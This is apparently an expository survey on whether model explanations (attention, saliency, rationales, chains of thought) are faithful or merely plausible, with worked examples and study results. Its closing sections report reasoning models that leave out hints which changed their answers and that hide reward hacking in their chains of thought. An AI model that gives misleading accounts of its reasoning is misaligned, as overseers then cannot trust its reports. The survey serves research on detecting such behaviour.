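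The third use is advice, where the user doesn't know the right answer. Some users decide how far to trust the model by checking whether its highlights look sensible. They need the highlights to be faithful, or at least to look worse when the model is wrong. Other users only want to learn which part of a document bears on the question, as with the medical codes. They need the passage to be good evidence, whether or not the model relied on it. The ethical objection has little force in this second case, provided that the system presents the passage as support for the code and not as the reason for its prediction.

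It also hardly matters whether a video game character's remarks about dodging trucks reflect how the program chose its moves, as long as players enjoy them. Faithfulness matters more for the search-and-rescue robots that Ehsan and colleagues also consider, because a human partner may risk a life by relying on the robot's stated reasons.

The ethical argument is strongest when people will act on an explanation as a description of the model, and weaker when they can check it against something else or when nothing depends on it.

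### What agreement with human rationales measures

Asking people to judge every explanation is expensive, so researchers often compare a model's highlights with words that annotators have marked in advance. *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers* (2024) follows this practice and gives "great movie" as a typical annotated rationale for a positive review. (The trade-off in the title is between plausibility and the classifier's performance, not between plausibility and faithfulness.)

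The annotators mark the words they think support the correct label without seeing the model, so two models that work differently have the same reference rationale. In Jacovi and Goldberg's film review example, an annotator would mark "disappointed". If a model classifies the review as negative because of the word "Iran", a faithful highlight of "Iran" gets no credit, while an unfaithful highlight of "disappointed" gets a perfect score.

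The problem is clearer when the model's prediction is wrong. If a model calls a negative review positive, the annotated words support a label the model didn't choose. A faithful explanation should show what caused the error, and agreement with the annotation would count against the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore advise against using human annotations to evaluate faithfulness, because annotations reflect what people think a model should do.

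Agreement with an annotator's highlights is an imperfect measure even of plausibility, because a review may contain several phrases that would each convince a reader, and the annotator may have marked only one.

### Do the two standards conflict?

Researchers commonly assume that more faithful explanations of a complex model are harder for people to accept. Lu and Ma (2024), in *Does Faithfulness Conflict with Plausibility?*, scored six explanation methods for faithfulness and plausibility, using two transformers, BERT and RoBERTa. The models classified film-review sentences by sentiment, spoken requests by intent, and newsgroup posts by topic.

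They measured plausibility by agreement with GPT-4, which ranked the words of each text by their contribution to the given label. As a check, they compared its rankings with those of one NLP researcher on 74 to 86 texts per model for sentiment and intent. The rank correlations were between 0.71 and 0.86.

For faithfulness, they used measures that include comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the predicted class's probability when the important words are removed, and sufficiency is the fall when only those words remain. High comprehensiveness and low sufficiency are better. They also scored GPT-4's own choice of words in this way. These are the results for the newsgroup posts:

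| Source of the ranking | BERT: comprehensiveness | BERT: sufficiency | RoBERTa: comprehensiveness | RoBERTa: sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 0.89 | −0.06 | 0.84 | −0.09 |
| LIME | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.57 | 0.34 |
| Attention weights | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Gradient times input | 0.27 | 0.56 | 0.23 | 0.52 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.22 | 0.61 | 0.22 | 0.52 |
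| Attention rollout | 0.13 | 0.68 | 0.12 | 0.65 |

Shapley values and LIME did best on faithfulness, partly as expected, because both methods score words by the effect of removing them. Their four most important words also overlapped with GPT-4's by more than 60% for sentiment and intent. Lu and Ma conclude that faithfulness and plausibility can be complementary and that developers could optimize a method for both.

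The evidence for plausibility is weaker than the 60% overlap suggests. The texts averaged between 7.4 and 8.9 words, so four words chosen at random would match about half of GPT-4's four. Over the full rankings, all the methods correlated only weakly with GPT-4.

GPT-4 saw the text and the label but had no access to the classifier, yet its choices looked more faithful than those of attention or the gradient methods. This is probably because these classifiers mostly relied on words that a sensible reader would also pick. In such cases, a plausible guess will often be faithful. A plausible explanation is not faithful when a model relies on something nobody would expect, which is when a developer most needs an explanation.

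*Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports experiments on image models in a setting with a deliberate shortcut, a feature that predicts the label for the wrong reason. Some training methods made the explanations more plausible but improved faithfulness less consistently. Another made the models more robust to changes in the shortcut but made the explanations less faithful. These results are evidence against inferring faithfulness from plausibility, or the reverse, but they don't show that improving one must harm the other.

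### Effects on people's decisions

User studies offer some evidence for both sides. According to the review of earlier work in *Perceived System Predictability* (2026), implausible explanations led people to underestimate an image classifier's accuracy. A faithful but strange explanation could therefore make people reject good predictions. The review also reports that people can prefer and trust an interface even when they perform worse with it, so high ratings like those in the Frogger studies do not guarantee better decisions.

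Convincing explanations can also make people rely too much on a model's predictions. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes a study in which rule-based and example-based explanations often increased people's reliance on predictions, including incorrect ones. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites similar findings for explanations written by language models.

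The value of an explanation may depend on when people receive it. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) proposes giving supporting explanations only when a user's trust is low. The hypothesis is that users would then reject good advice less often, without an equal increase in how often they accept bad advice. This approach uses explanations to persuade, which Jacovi and Goldberg object to, though its purpose is to improve the user's own decisions.

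Explanations that people can check may avoid some of the problem of misplaced trust. *Trust Me on This* (Łajewska and Balog, 2026) studied systems that answer questions from retrieved documents. Naming the sources raised trust more than any other kind of explanation, but only for factual or technical questions. People's trust still did not always match the quality of the answers.

A passage or argument chosen only because it supports an answer can still mislead. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), participants decided whether to accept a language model's solutions to problems. Those who had some idea of how to solve a problem did best, and were least likely to accept a wrong solution, when the explanation gave points both for and against the solution. A summary of the model's reasoning helped them least. Participants who could not solve the problem at all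 did about equally well with either explanation, but accepted fewer wrong solutions when they saw both sides.

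## How faithfulness can be tested

User studies can show whether an explanation convinces or helps people, but not whether it is faithful. To test faithfulness, researchers have to compare the explanation with the model's behaviour. They disagree about which comparison counts, and much of the 2019 dispute was about this.

### Three assumptions behind the tests

Jacovi and Goldberg identified three assumptions behind the tests in use, without endorsing them:

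- The Model Assumption is that two models make the same predictions if, and only if, they reason in the same way.
- The Prediction Assumption is that a model's decisions on similar inputs are similar if, and only if, its reasoning is similar.
- The Linearity Assumption is that some parts of the input matter more than others, and that each part contributes independently of the rest.

The first two are far more useful for refuting a method than for confirming one. A single counterexample refutes it, but confirming it would require checking every model that makes the same predictions, or a vast number of inputs.

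Under the Model Assumption, a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for two models that make the same decisions. Jacovi and Goldberg find this assumption mainly in Wiegreffe and Pinter's work, where adversarially trained models imitated a classifier's predictions with different attention weights.

Two simple programs show what is wrong with the Model Assumption. Both add up the whole numbers from 1 to $n$, but one adds them in turn and the other computes $n(n+1)/2$. They return the same result for every $n$, such as 5,050 for $n = 100$. For that input, a faithful account of the first program describes 99 additions, and one of the second describes an addition, a multiplication and a division. Under the Model Assumption, a method that gave these two correct accounts would be unfaithful, because the programs' outputs are always the same.

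Trained networks can differ in a similar way. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) cites work showing that models with identical performance can have very different internal mechanisms, and that explanations of the same input can then contradict each other. Equal performance is a weaker condition than the two programs' agreement on every input, since two models can each get 90% right and make different mistakes.

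Half of the assumption still holds, because two models that reason in the same way must make the same predictions. This half is useful when the explanation is itself a small model, such as a decision tree. If the tree's decisions differ from the network's, the tree can't accurately describe how the network reaches its own. Researchers use the term "fidelity" for how often the two models' decisions match. High fidelity doesn't prove faithfulness, though, as Rudin's example of the rule about race showed.

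Under the Prediction Assumption, a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for similar inputs with similar outputs. Jacovi and Goldberg group Jain and Wallace's study under this assumption because it found different heatmaps for nearly the same decision on one text. The study fits only loosely, since the trained model produces one heatmap per text and the experimenters searched for the others. Zheng and colleagues provide a clearer example, as they tested whether replacing a word with a near-synonym changed the rationale.

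This assumption also has exceptions. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) cites findings that BERT classifiers trained on IMDb learn to largely ignore a review's text when it contains an explicit rating such as "3 out of 10". If such a rating is deleted from a hostile review, the text is almost identical and the prediction is still negative, but the classifier now relies on the reviewer's other words instead of the rating, so a faithful highlight has to change.

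"Similar" is also hard to define for text. An experimenter can change every pixel of an image too slightly to see, but the smallest change to a sentence is usually a whole word, and one word can reverse the meaning.

Erasure tests, such as Serrano and Smith's, rely on the Linearity Assumption. Jain and Wallace's consistency criterion partly relies on it too, because it compares attention with the effect of deleting one word at a time. Bastings and colleagues broke this assumption by training classifiers on texts in which the order of two made-up tokens, here called K and L, determined the label. The label was negative if K came before L and positive if L came before K, and either token alone did not indicate the label.

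Suppose the rest of the text is neutral, and the model gives "negative" a probability of 1 when K comes before L, and 0.5 when one or both are missing. Deleting either token alone lowers the probability by 0.5, but so does deleting both, so their contributions are not independent. A heatmap could correctly shade both tokens, but it would shade them the same way in a positive text that differs only in their order.

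### Agreement between methods

Jain and Wallace's consistency results raised the question of how well other methods agree with each other. Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021), in *Order in the Court*, compared attention with five saliency methods: LIME, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT (which passes relevance backwards through the network), and two methods that build on the last two to approximate Shapley values. They used a BiLSTM like Jain and Wallace's and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on five datasets of single and paired texts. For DistilBERT they computed attention by rollout. These are the average values of Kendall's τ, leaving out comparisons between a method and its own Shapley variant:

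| Comparison | BiLSTM | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency methods with each other | 0.43 | 0.11 |
| Saliency methods with attention | 0.18 | 0.17 |

Across both models, the average τ was 0.27 among the saliency methods and 0.17 between those methods and attention. A τ of 0.11 means two methods put only about 55% of word pairs in the same order. On film-review sentences, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT agreed closely in the BiLSTM (0.87) but hardly at all in DistilBERT (0.05).

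For the BiLSTM, these results support Jain and Wallace's comparison, since attention is the one that differs from the others. But this BiLSTM hardly depended on attention, because giving every word equal weight changed its accuracy by less than one percentage point on each of the five datasets. Wiegreffe and Pinter would therefore have considered them all poor tests.

In DistilBERT, attention agreed with the saliency methods slightly more than those methods agreed with each other. Rejecting attention for low agreement under the consistency criterion would therefore mean rejecting the saliency methods here too.

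Neely and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop using agreement between methods to evaluate explanations. A ranking captures only a small part of what a model does, so several different rankings may be equally faithful. If two words together reveal that one sentence contradicts another, there may be no fact about which matters more. Part of the disagreement may also come from words that hardly matter, because Neely and colleagues, too, ranked every token and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ.

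High agreement isn't good evidence of faithfulness either, since two methods can agree because they are built alike. Integrated gradients and the Shapley variant based on it reached a τ of 0.97 on film-review sentences in the BiLSTM. Neely and colleagues also criticize Mohankumar and colleagues for using agreement as evidence. The Diversity LSTM's attention became more like gradients, but that makes it more faithful only if the gradients were faithful.

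### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Erasure tests avoid this problem by comparing the explanation with the model itself. The two best-known measures come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a collection of seven datasets with rationales that people have marked. Both Jain and Wallace were among its authors. Let $p(x)$ be the probability the model gives to its predicted class for the full text $x$, and let $r$ be the rationale. Then

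$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(x) - p(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = p(x) - p(r),$$

where $x \setminus r$ is the text without the rationale, and $p(r)$ is the probability when the model sees only the rationale. As in Lu and Ma's results, high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency are better. Sufficiency is negative when the model is more confident without the other words.

Suppose a model gives a review a 0.90 probability of being negative, and two methods offer different rationales:

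| | Probability without the rationale | Probability from the rationale alone | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale A | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60 | 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05 |
| Rationale B | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70 | 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30 |

B is better on comprehensiveness and A on sufficiency. This could happen if A were a complete verdict, such as "a waste of time", in a review with further complaints elsewhere. B might consist of words from several complaints. These words are hard to interpret out of context, but removing them leaves little evidence in the review.

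The opposite rankings of A and B also show that the words affect one another's contributions to the model's score, contrary to the Linearity Assumption. If every word added a fixed amount to the score, the rationale with more of the total would leave less behind, so it would win on both measures. This would remain true if the model turned the total into a probability with the function $\sigma$.

Comparisons are fair only between rationales of similar length, because the full text gets a perfect sufficiency score of 0 but is useless to a reader. DeYoung and colleagues also average the scores over rationales containing the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens. They say the best way to measure faithfulness is an open question and offer their measures as a starting point.

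### Criteria that rank explanations in opposite orders

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that such reversals extend beyond these two measures. It adds a third, infidelity, which treats each word's score as a prediction of how much the model's output will fall when that word is missing. Infidelity is the average squared error of these predictions, so lower is better.

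In their example, the input has four features, which we can treat as words. If we convert their numbers to probabilities, the model gives the full text a probability of 1, and removing one word lowers it by 0.60, 0.15, 0.10 or 0.05, depending on the word. Three explanations score the words differently, and the two highest-scoring words in each serve as its rationale.

| Scores for words 1 to 4 | Rationale | Infidelity | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
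|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 | Words 1 and 2 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| 0.10, 0.20, 0.15, 0.05 | Words 2 and 3 | 0.064 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| 0.10, 0.05, 0.20, 0.15 | Words 3 and 4 | 0.070 | 0.70 | 0.95 |

Each explanation scores best on one measure. The one that perfectly predicts the effect of removing each word on its own scores worst on the other two. Word 1 has a large effect when the other three words are present, but words 1 and 2 alone give a probability of only 0.05.

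Shanklin and colleagues argue that none of these measures is correct in general, because the same explanation can be read as making different claims. A rationale could mean that the prediction depends on the selected words, or that those words are enough to produce it. Shading in a heatmap could mean either of these, or only that the vector at that position had a large weight. An explanation is faithful only if its claim is true, but its purpose has to determine what that claim is.

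Their main example is credit. In the United States, a lender that refuses a loan must state the principal reasons. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed using Shapley values to choose them. Suppose a short credit history and high card balances together raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but neither raises it alone. Late payments raise it by 3 and recent loan applications by 2.5, each independently. Shapley values divide the 4 equally between the first two factors, giving each 2, so a notice that lists two reasons names late payments and recent applications. Yet correcting either the credit history or the balances would remove the full 4, more than correcting either of the named factors. If the lender had recorded the balances wrongly, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check them.

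Ranking the factors by the effect of changing each one alone would fix this case but not all others. If two factors are present and either is enough to trigger a penalty, changing one has no effect, so the notice would omit both. Shanklin and colleagues do not settle which ranking the law should prefer. Their framework identifies the choices a test involves, but someone still has to defend those choices for each use.

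### Texts with missing words

Hooker and colleagues objected that when an erasure test changes a prediction, it is hard to tell whether the cause is the missing evidence or the strangeness of the shortened text. Saliency methods that delete words have the same problem.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, consider this objection too weak. They say that for a particular trained model, replacing the words clearly caused the prediction to change. Their own objection draws on Jacovi and Goldberg's idea that an explanation should convey what its readers expect. People expect importance scores to reflect what the model learned from its data, but for unfamiliar inputs the scores partly reflect chance factors in training.

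Suppose someone trains BERT to classify single words as positive or negative, then measures a word's importance by how much the predicted probability changes when the mask token, which stands for a missing word, replaces it. The new input is always a mask token by itself, which never appeared in the training data for this task, so the model's output for it depends largely on the random seed and other settings. If one training run gives the mask token a 0.5 probability of being positive and another gives it 0.9, a word with a probability of 0.95 in both runs has an importance of 0.45 in the first and 0.05 in the second.

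Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing words from a text. They removed the same random words each time and measured how much accuracy fell, assuming that a larger fall meant the altered text was less familiar to the model. Accuracy fell least when they used the mask token or blocked attention to the removed words. In BERT, replacing word vectors with zeros lowered accuracy on film-review sentences by up to 10 percentage points more than using the mask token did.

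Filling the gaps with words that a language model considers likely was often more than 10 points worse than the best method, which is surprising because it should produce the most natural text. Accuracy may be a misleading measure here, because the filled-in text can be familiar but contain false evidence, as when the language model fills the gap in "a ___ film" with "great".

Their remedy is to train models to be familiar with texts that have missing words. For every training text, they add a copy that has the same label but keeps only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the words. Across six datasets, this lowered accuracy on complete texts by an average of 0.7 points and raised accuracy on texts with missing words by up to 22.9 points.

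The new training also changed the faithfulness scores. One of their methods draws many rationales at random and keeps the one with the best score. Its comprehensiveness fell from 56 to 32 points on questions about Wikipedia passages, and its sufficiency rose from −1.5 to 15.4 points on natural language inference. The search had found fragments that kept the ordinary model at least as confident, on average, as the full sentences did. It could no longer find them after the new training, which suggests that many of the fragments had worked because the ordinary model reacted oddly to incomplete text. However, the two models may also differ in how they use complete texts.

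That difference limits the remedy, since training a new model doesn't explain the one already in use. One alternative, from Hooker and colleagues, is to delete the features a method highlights from all the training data and retrain, but this evaluates the method over a whole dataset, not a single explanation. Another, EVAL-X, uses a separate model trained on incomplete inputs, but Hase and colleagues object that its scores may not reflect how faithful an explanation is to the original model.

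Madsen and colleagues make familiarity part of the definition of faithfulness. They work at Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable models, and their paper describes its own model, Steerling-8B. They require two things of a faithful explanation. The first, agreement, is that the explanation correctly predicts what happens when someone changes the input or an internal variable:

$$|\Delta \ell - \hat{\Delta} \ell| \leq \xi,$$

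where $\hat{\Delta}\ell$ is the change in the output score that the explanation predicts, $\Delta\ell$ is the observed change, and $\xi$ is a tolerance. The second, validity, is that training prepared the model for this kind of change. Steerling-8B learns by restoring masked tokens, so masked tokens are familiar to it.

This definition is more precise than "reflects the reasoning process", but testers still have to choose the tolerance and the set of changes. Steerling-8B's score for an input token is the observed effect of masking that token, so checking the score against that effect tests nothing. A real test would mask several tokens at once. The obvious forecast is then the sum of their scores, which again relies on the Linearity Assumption. In the earlier example where either "waste" or "awful" is enough, both words score zero, so the forecast is that masking both would have no effect,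 but it would change the prediction.

An explanation can also predict a model's behaviour correctly and still mislead the reader. Madsen and colleagues give an example for explanations in terms of internal concepts, where a variable labelled "sports" also carries information about gender. The explanation might predict the effect of changing the variable exactly, but a reader would not learn that gender was involved. Madsen and colleagues therefore make accurate labels a separate requirement.

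### Planted shortcuts

Researchers could check an explanation directly if they already knew which words a model relied on. To create such a case, Bastings and colleagues planted a shortcut, a simple rule that predicts the label. The rule depended on tokens that occur nowhere else in the data, such as K and L above. They copied some of the training texts, inserted the tokens at random positions and set the labels according to the rule. Adding these copies made the dataset 20% larger. They trained one model on this larger dataset and another on the original.

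Two checks showed that the first model used the shortcut. On new texts with the tokens, it was right at least 99.7% of the time, while the model trained on the original data was right 50% of the time, which is chance level. The rest of the text therefore did not help to predict the label, so the first model must have relied on the tokens.

They tried three shortcuts. In the simplest, a single token gives away the label. In the second, a token does so only if another special token is also present. The third is the ordered pair. Precision is the share of the planted tokens among an explanation's top one or two. The table gives it for film-review sentences, with the three shortcuts in that order:

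| Method | BiLSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the gradient | 0.95, 0.50, 0.51 | 0.99, 0.99, 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.00, 0.76, 0.92 | 0.29, 0.58, 0.31 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.00, 0.87, 0.71 | 0.71, 0.58, 0.71 |
| LIME | 1.00, 0.84, 0.85 | 0.98, 0.88, 0.77 |

The integrated gradients in the table start from the vector for unknown words in the BiLSTM and from the mask token in BERT. LIME uses 3,000 altered copies of each text.

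The best method for BERT was also the simplest, but it can't show whether a word counted for or against the prediction. That matters less when a developer only wants to find a suspicious word. In the BiLSTM, the same method found only about half of the planted tokens in two-token shortcuts. Gradient times input found every one-token shortcut in the BiLSTM but performed poorly in BERT.

Small changes to a saliency method had large effects on its results. Averaging the numbers in BERT's gradient instead of taking its length reduced precision on the single-token shortcut from 0.99 to about 0.4, probably because positive and negative numbers cancel out. On full-length IMDb reviews, integrated gradients found the single token in 99% of cases when starting from the mask token, but in only 28% when starting from the padding token used to fill up short texts. A developer who follows Bastings and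 Filippova's advice to use saliency methods therefore has to choose the exact version as well as the method.

This test is the most direct because it doesn't require comparison with another explanation method or removing words from texts. But a method that finds an artificial token that completely determines the label may still miss a real cue that only makes a label more or less likely. Bastings and colleagues used English texts with two classes and trained each model once. They didn't test attention, so their results don't show how well it would have performed.

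### Grading faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg object to using tests only to prove a method unfaithful by finding a case in which its explanation fails. They expect every method to fail somewhere, because an explanation simplifies the model's reasoning and so loses information. If there are fewer possible explanations than ways of reaching a decision, some different decision processes must share an explanation. They call strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and want researchers to instead measure how faithful a method is.

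Their argument is slightly hasty because an incomplete statement, such as a report of a single attention weight, can still be exactly true. Counterexamples are also still useful against general claims, such as the claim that a large weight always means an important word.

Still, a developer rarely needs a method that never fails. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest grading faithfulness in two ways. One grade would apply to a model and task, so a method might be faithful enough for film reviews but not for question answering. The other would apply to groups of similar inputs, or even a single input, so people could rely on some explanations from a method that is unreliable elsewhere. Jacovi and Goldberg leave the formal definition to future research.

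A faithfulness grade would have to specify the explanation's claim, the changes to the input that tested it, and the texts and model the result covers, so a score of 0.7 alone would not be enough. A modest statement that meets these conditions is "In this BERT classifier, the top-ranked word was the planted one in 99% of test sentences."

A rationale's comprehensiveness score should also be compared with the best score possible for a rationale of the same length. If a model's evidence is spread over a whole review, no short rationale can score high, so a low score doesn't show that the method is poor. For example, if a method's rationale scores 0.27 and the best possible one scores 0.30, the method has done nearly as well as any method could at that length. Hase and colleagues could find the best rationale exactly only for short texts, typically of ten or fewer tokens, but a search can give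 an estimate for longer ones.

A high average faithfulness score can hide the failures that matter most. Suppose a system makes 1,000 bail recommendations, of which 970 depend on the defendant's criminal record and 30 on the word "black". A method that always highlights the criminal record is right in 97% of cases but never reveals that the word "black" influenced the others. An evaluation for this use would have to measure how often the method exposes improper reasons when they are present. Developers could estimate that by planting improper reasons in a copy of the model, but only ones they have thought of.

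## Explanations that language models write

Heatmaps and extractive rationales can only highlight words in the input. Language models can also explain their outputs in sentences, which can be fluent and plausible but give a false account of how the model produced the output. The dispute over faithfulness has therefore largely moved from attention weights to written explanations.

### One network for the answer and the explanation

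For some questions, no selection of input words explains the answer. *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith, 2020) gives the example "While eating a hamburger with friends, what are people trying to do?", with "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion" as choices. The reason to choose "have fun" is that eating a hamburger with friends usually means a good time, and highlighting words in the question can't express that.

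They compared two ways of producing written explanations with T5, a language model with 220 million parameters. In the pipeline, which resembles FRESH, one network writes an explanation and another uses the explanation and the list of choices to pick the answer. In the joint design, a single network writes the answer and then an explanation.

The pipeline did poorly. A network trained on explanations written by people could guess the right answer from 62% of the joint network's explanations on one commonsense dataset, but from only 53% of the pipeline's. Even human explanations were often not enough to identify the answer. Adding the question raised accuracy from 85% to 90% on that dataset, and from 69% to 81% on a later version. Making the prediction depend on the explanation alone therefore lowers accuracy more here than it did for film reviews.

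The joint design doesn't guarantee faithfulness, since the network might learn to answer questions and to imitate human explanations as two unrelated skills. Wiegreffe and colleagues looked for a connection in two ways. They added random noise to the word vectors and found that the answers and the explanations broke down at about the same level of noise. They also used gradients to find the words that mattered most to the answer, masked them and retrained the network. This harmed the explanations more than masking random words did, and masking the words that mattered most to the explanation likewise harmed the answers.

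They call these conditions necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, and the conditions are easy to meet. At the noise level where both the answer and the explanation failed, the explanation for the hamburger question had become "a hamburger is a hamburger". Noise that strong would make even two unrelated skills fail at once. Two separate networks, one for answers and one for explanations, would probably also rely on many of the same informative words.

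### Reasoning written before the answer

A chain of thought is a series of reasoning steps that a language model writes before answering. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, treats it separately from other written explanations. A chain of thought can influence the answer because the model's next words depend on everything it has already written, while an explanation written after the answer can't have influenced it. But the question also remains in the input, so the answer doesn't have to depend on the chain, whereas the predictor in FRESH receives only the snippet.

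Turpin and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model's chain of thought reveals what changed its answer. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) describes the method. The researchers add a cue to the prompt, such as a suggested answer or a set of worked examples in which the right option is always A. If the cue changes the model's answer and the chain of thought doesn't mention it, they count the chain as unfaithful. The cues repeatedly changed the models' answers, and the chains gave other reasons.

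*Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) gives an example of how convincing a language model's explanations can be. The experimenters asked a model whether "David Silva took a throw in" is a plausible sentence. When option B was "plausible", the model chose B and explained that throw-ins are common in football. When they swapped the options, it chose B again, which now meant "implausible", and explained that goalkeepers or defenders usually take throws, not midfielders. The letter B is a more likely cause of these choices than anything about football, although a single pair of answers could also differ by chance.

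Parcalabescu and Frank object that a model may not recognize the cue, in which case nobody should expect the model to report it. Even if they are right, the explanation still leaves out what changed the answer.

Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut the model's chain of thought short, inserted mistakes into it or replaced it with dots, and checked whether the answer changed. If the answer stayed the same, the model hadn't needed the chain. Parcalabescu and Frank point out that chains of thought improved accuracy only slightly in those experiments, so the models may have worked from the question alone. In that case the chain didn't cause the answer, but it might still describe steps the model carried out internally.

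### Training for plausibility

Agarwal and colleagues argue that the training of language models favours plausible explanations over faithful ones. Models first learn to continue text written by people, so their explanations resemble human explanations. Developers then train them with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that human raters prefer. Raters can judge whether an explanation is coherent, but they can't see whether it matches the model's computation. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that this second stage may even make explanations less faithful.

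One example is a model that predicts the risk of epilepsy from medical records. Its explanation lists white blood cell count and serotonin levels, which reassures the physician, but the prediction depends on which day of the week the appointment falls on. Neither stage of training would penalize that explanation.

This argument about incentives gives a good reason to distrust plausibility as evidence of faithfulness, but whether training on human feedback makes explanations less faithful has to be tested empirically.

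### Comparing the answer with its explanation

Parcalabescu and Frank argue that existing tests of written explanations measure self-consistency rather than faithfulness, because they compare some of a model's outputs with others. A model could produce its answers and its explanations by different internal processes and still have the two be consistent.

They ran the tests on 11 open models and five tasks, with 100 examples per task. For one Llama 2 model on natural language inference, the share of explanations that passed ranged from 1% to 65%, depending on the test. Some of this spread is expected because some tests concern explanations written after the answer and others concern chains of thought. But pass rates on the chain-of-thought tests alone ranged from 1% to 58%.

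The results for GPT-2, a much weaker model, show that a model can pass a faithfulness test just because its answers hardly react to changes in the text. On natural language inference, it passed the test with biasing cues in 100% of cases, because the cues changed no answers and so there was no change to explain. It failed the test that replaces the chain of thought with dots in 100% of cases, because removing the chain changed no answers either.

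Parcalabescu and Frank propose a measure that doesn't alter the prompt in this way. It uses Shapley values to estimate how much each input word contributes to the answer and to the explanation, then computes the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

$$\text{CC-SHAP} = \cos\left(c^{\text{answer}},\, c^{\text{explanation}}\right).$$

Suppose three input words contribute 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to the answer, but 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 to the explanation. The score, which is the cosine similarity of the two lists, is about 0.33, compared with 1 for identical lists. It is still called a measure of self-consistency.

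Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2024), in *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, extend the comparison to the inside of the network with a technique called activation patching:

1. They run the model on a question such as "What kind of parents make the happiest child?" and record the activations, the internal vectors at every word and layer.
2. They replace a few words so that the right answer changes, for example "parents" with "action", and run the model again.
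3. During this altered run, they put back one recorded vector and measure how much the probability of the original output rises.

Repeating the last step for every word and layer gives a map of which vectors matter to the answer. A second map shows which vectors matter to the explanation the model writes after the answer. Causal Faithfulness is the cosine between the two maps. The table gives this score for six Gemma-2 models, with the version before instruction tuning (training to follow requests) first and the tuned version second.

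| Parameters | Commonsense questions | Recognizing illogical statements |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 0.13, 0.25 | −0.06, 0.44 |
| 9 billion | 0.18, 0.39 | 0.24, 0.40 |
| 27 billion | 0.34, 0.37 | 0.39, 0.51 |

The tuned models scored higher throughout. Parcalabescu and Frank also found that chat models tended to be more self-consistent than the models they were tuned from. These results are weak evidence against the suggestion that training on human preferences makes explanations less faithful. They are weak because an untuned model may score lower only from failing to treat the prompt as a request to explain its previous answer.

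Yeo and colleagues also used GPT-4o to rate the plausibility of the explanations, and found that the ratings correlated positively with Causal Faithfulness. They urge caution because the sample was small. Their plot compares models, so the correlation may mean only that more capable models do better on both measures. It doesn't show that the more plausible of two explanations from one model is more likely to be faithful.

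The two standards diverge in one of their printed examples. Both 27-billion-parameter models answered "loving couple" to the question about parents. The tuned model explained that such a couple provides a supportive and nurturing environment, and scored 0.56. The untuned model wrote that birth, sex and adoption "are related to the parents, but loving couple best describes parents", and scored 0.70. The score depends on which vectors contributed to the text, not on whether the text's claims are true.

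### Hints that reasoning models leave out

Reasoning models are language models trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write long chains of thought. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested two of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, with a method much like Turpin's. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) summarizes the study. The researchers added six kinds of hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at the cases where a hint changed the model's answer. Claude's chains of thought mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%. The chains that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity alone does not explain the omissions.

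The study also examined reward hacking, where a model learns to earn its training reward in a way the developers didn't intend. When reinforcement learning led models to exploit hints more often, they mentioned this in their chains of thought in under 2% of cases.

Young repeated the hint test on 12 models whose parameters are public, from nine developers, using 498 questions. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. Seed-1.6-Flash acknowledged the hint in 39.7% of its cases, the lowest rate, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale in 89.9%, the highest. Training method predicted this rate better than model size did. Models acknowledged hints least often when the hints appealed to consistency (35.5%) or to sycophancy (53.9%), the tendency to agree with the user.

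These percentages depend a good deal on who or what judges whether a chain acknowledges a hint. Young reports that three automatic methods, applied to the same 10,276 cases, gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. For sycophancy hints, agreement between two of the methods was barely better than chance. So the difference between 25% and 39% in the Anthropic study means little unless both rates came from the same method.

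The rate of acknowledgement also depends on which text is searched. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only about 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that models recognize the influence and systematically suppress it in their answers. But the answers may omit it simply because they are short and leave out most of the reasoning.

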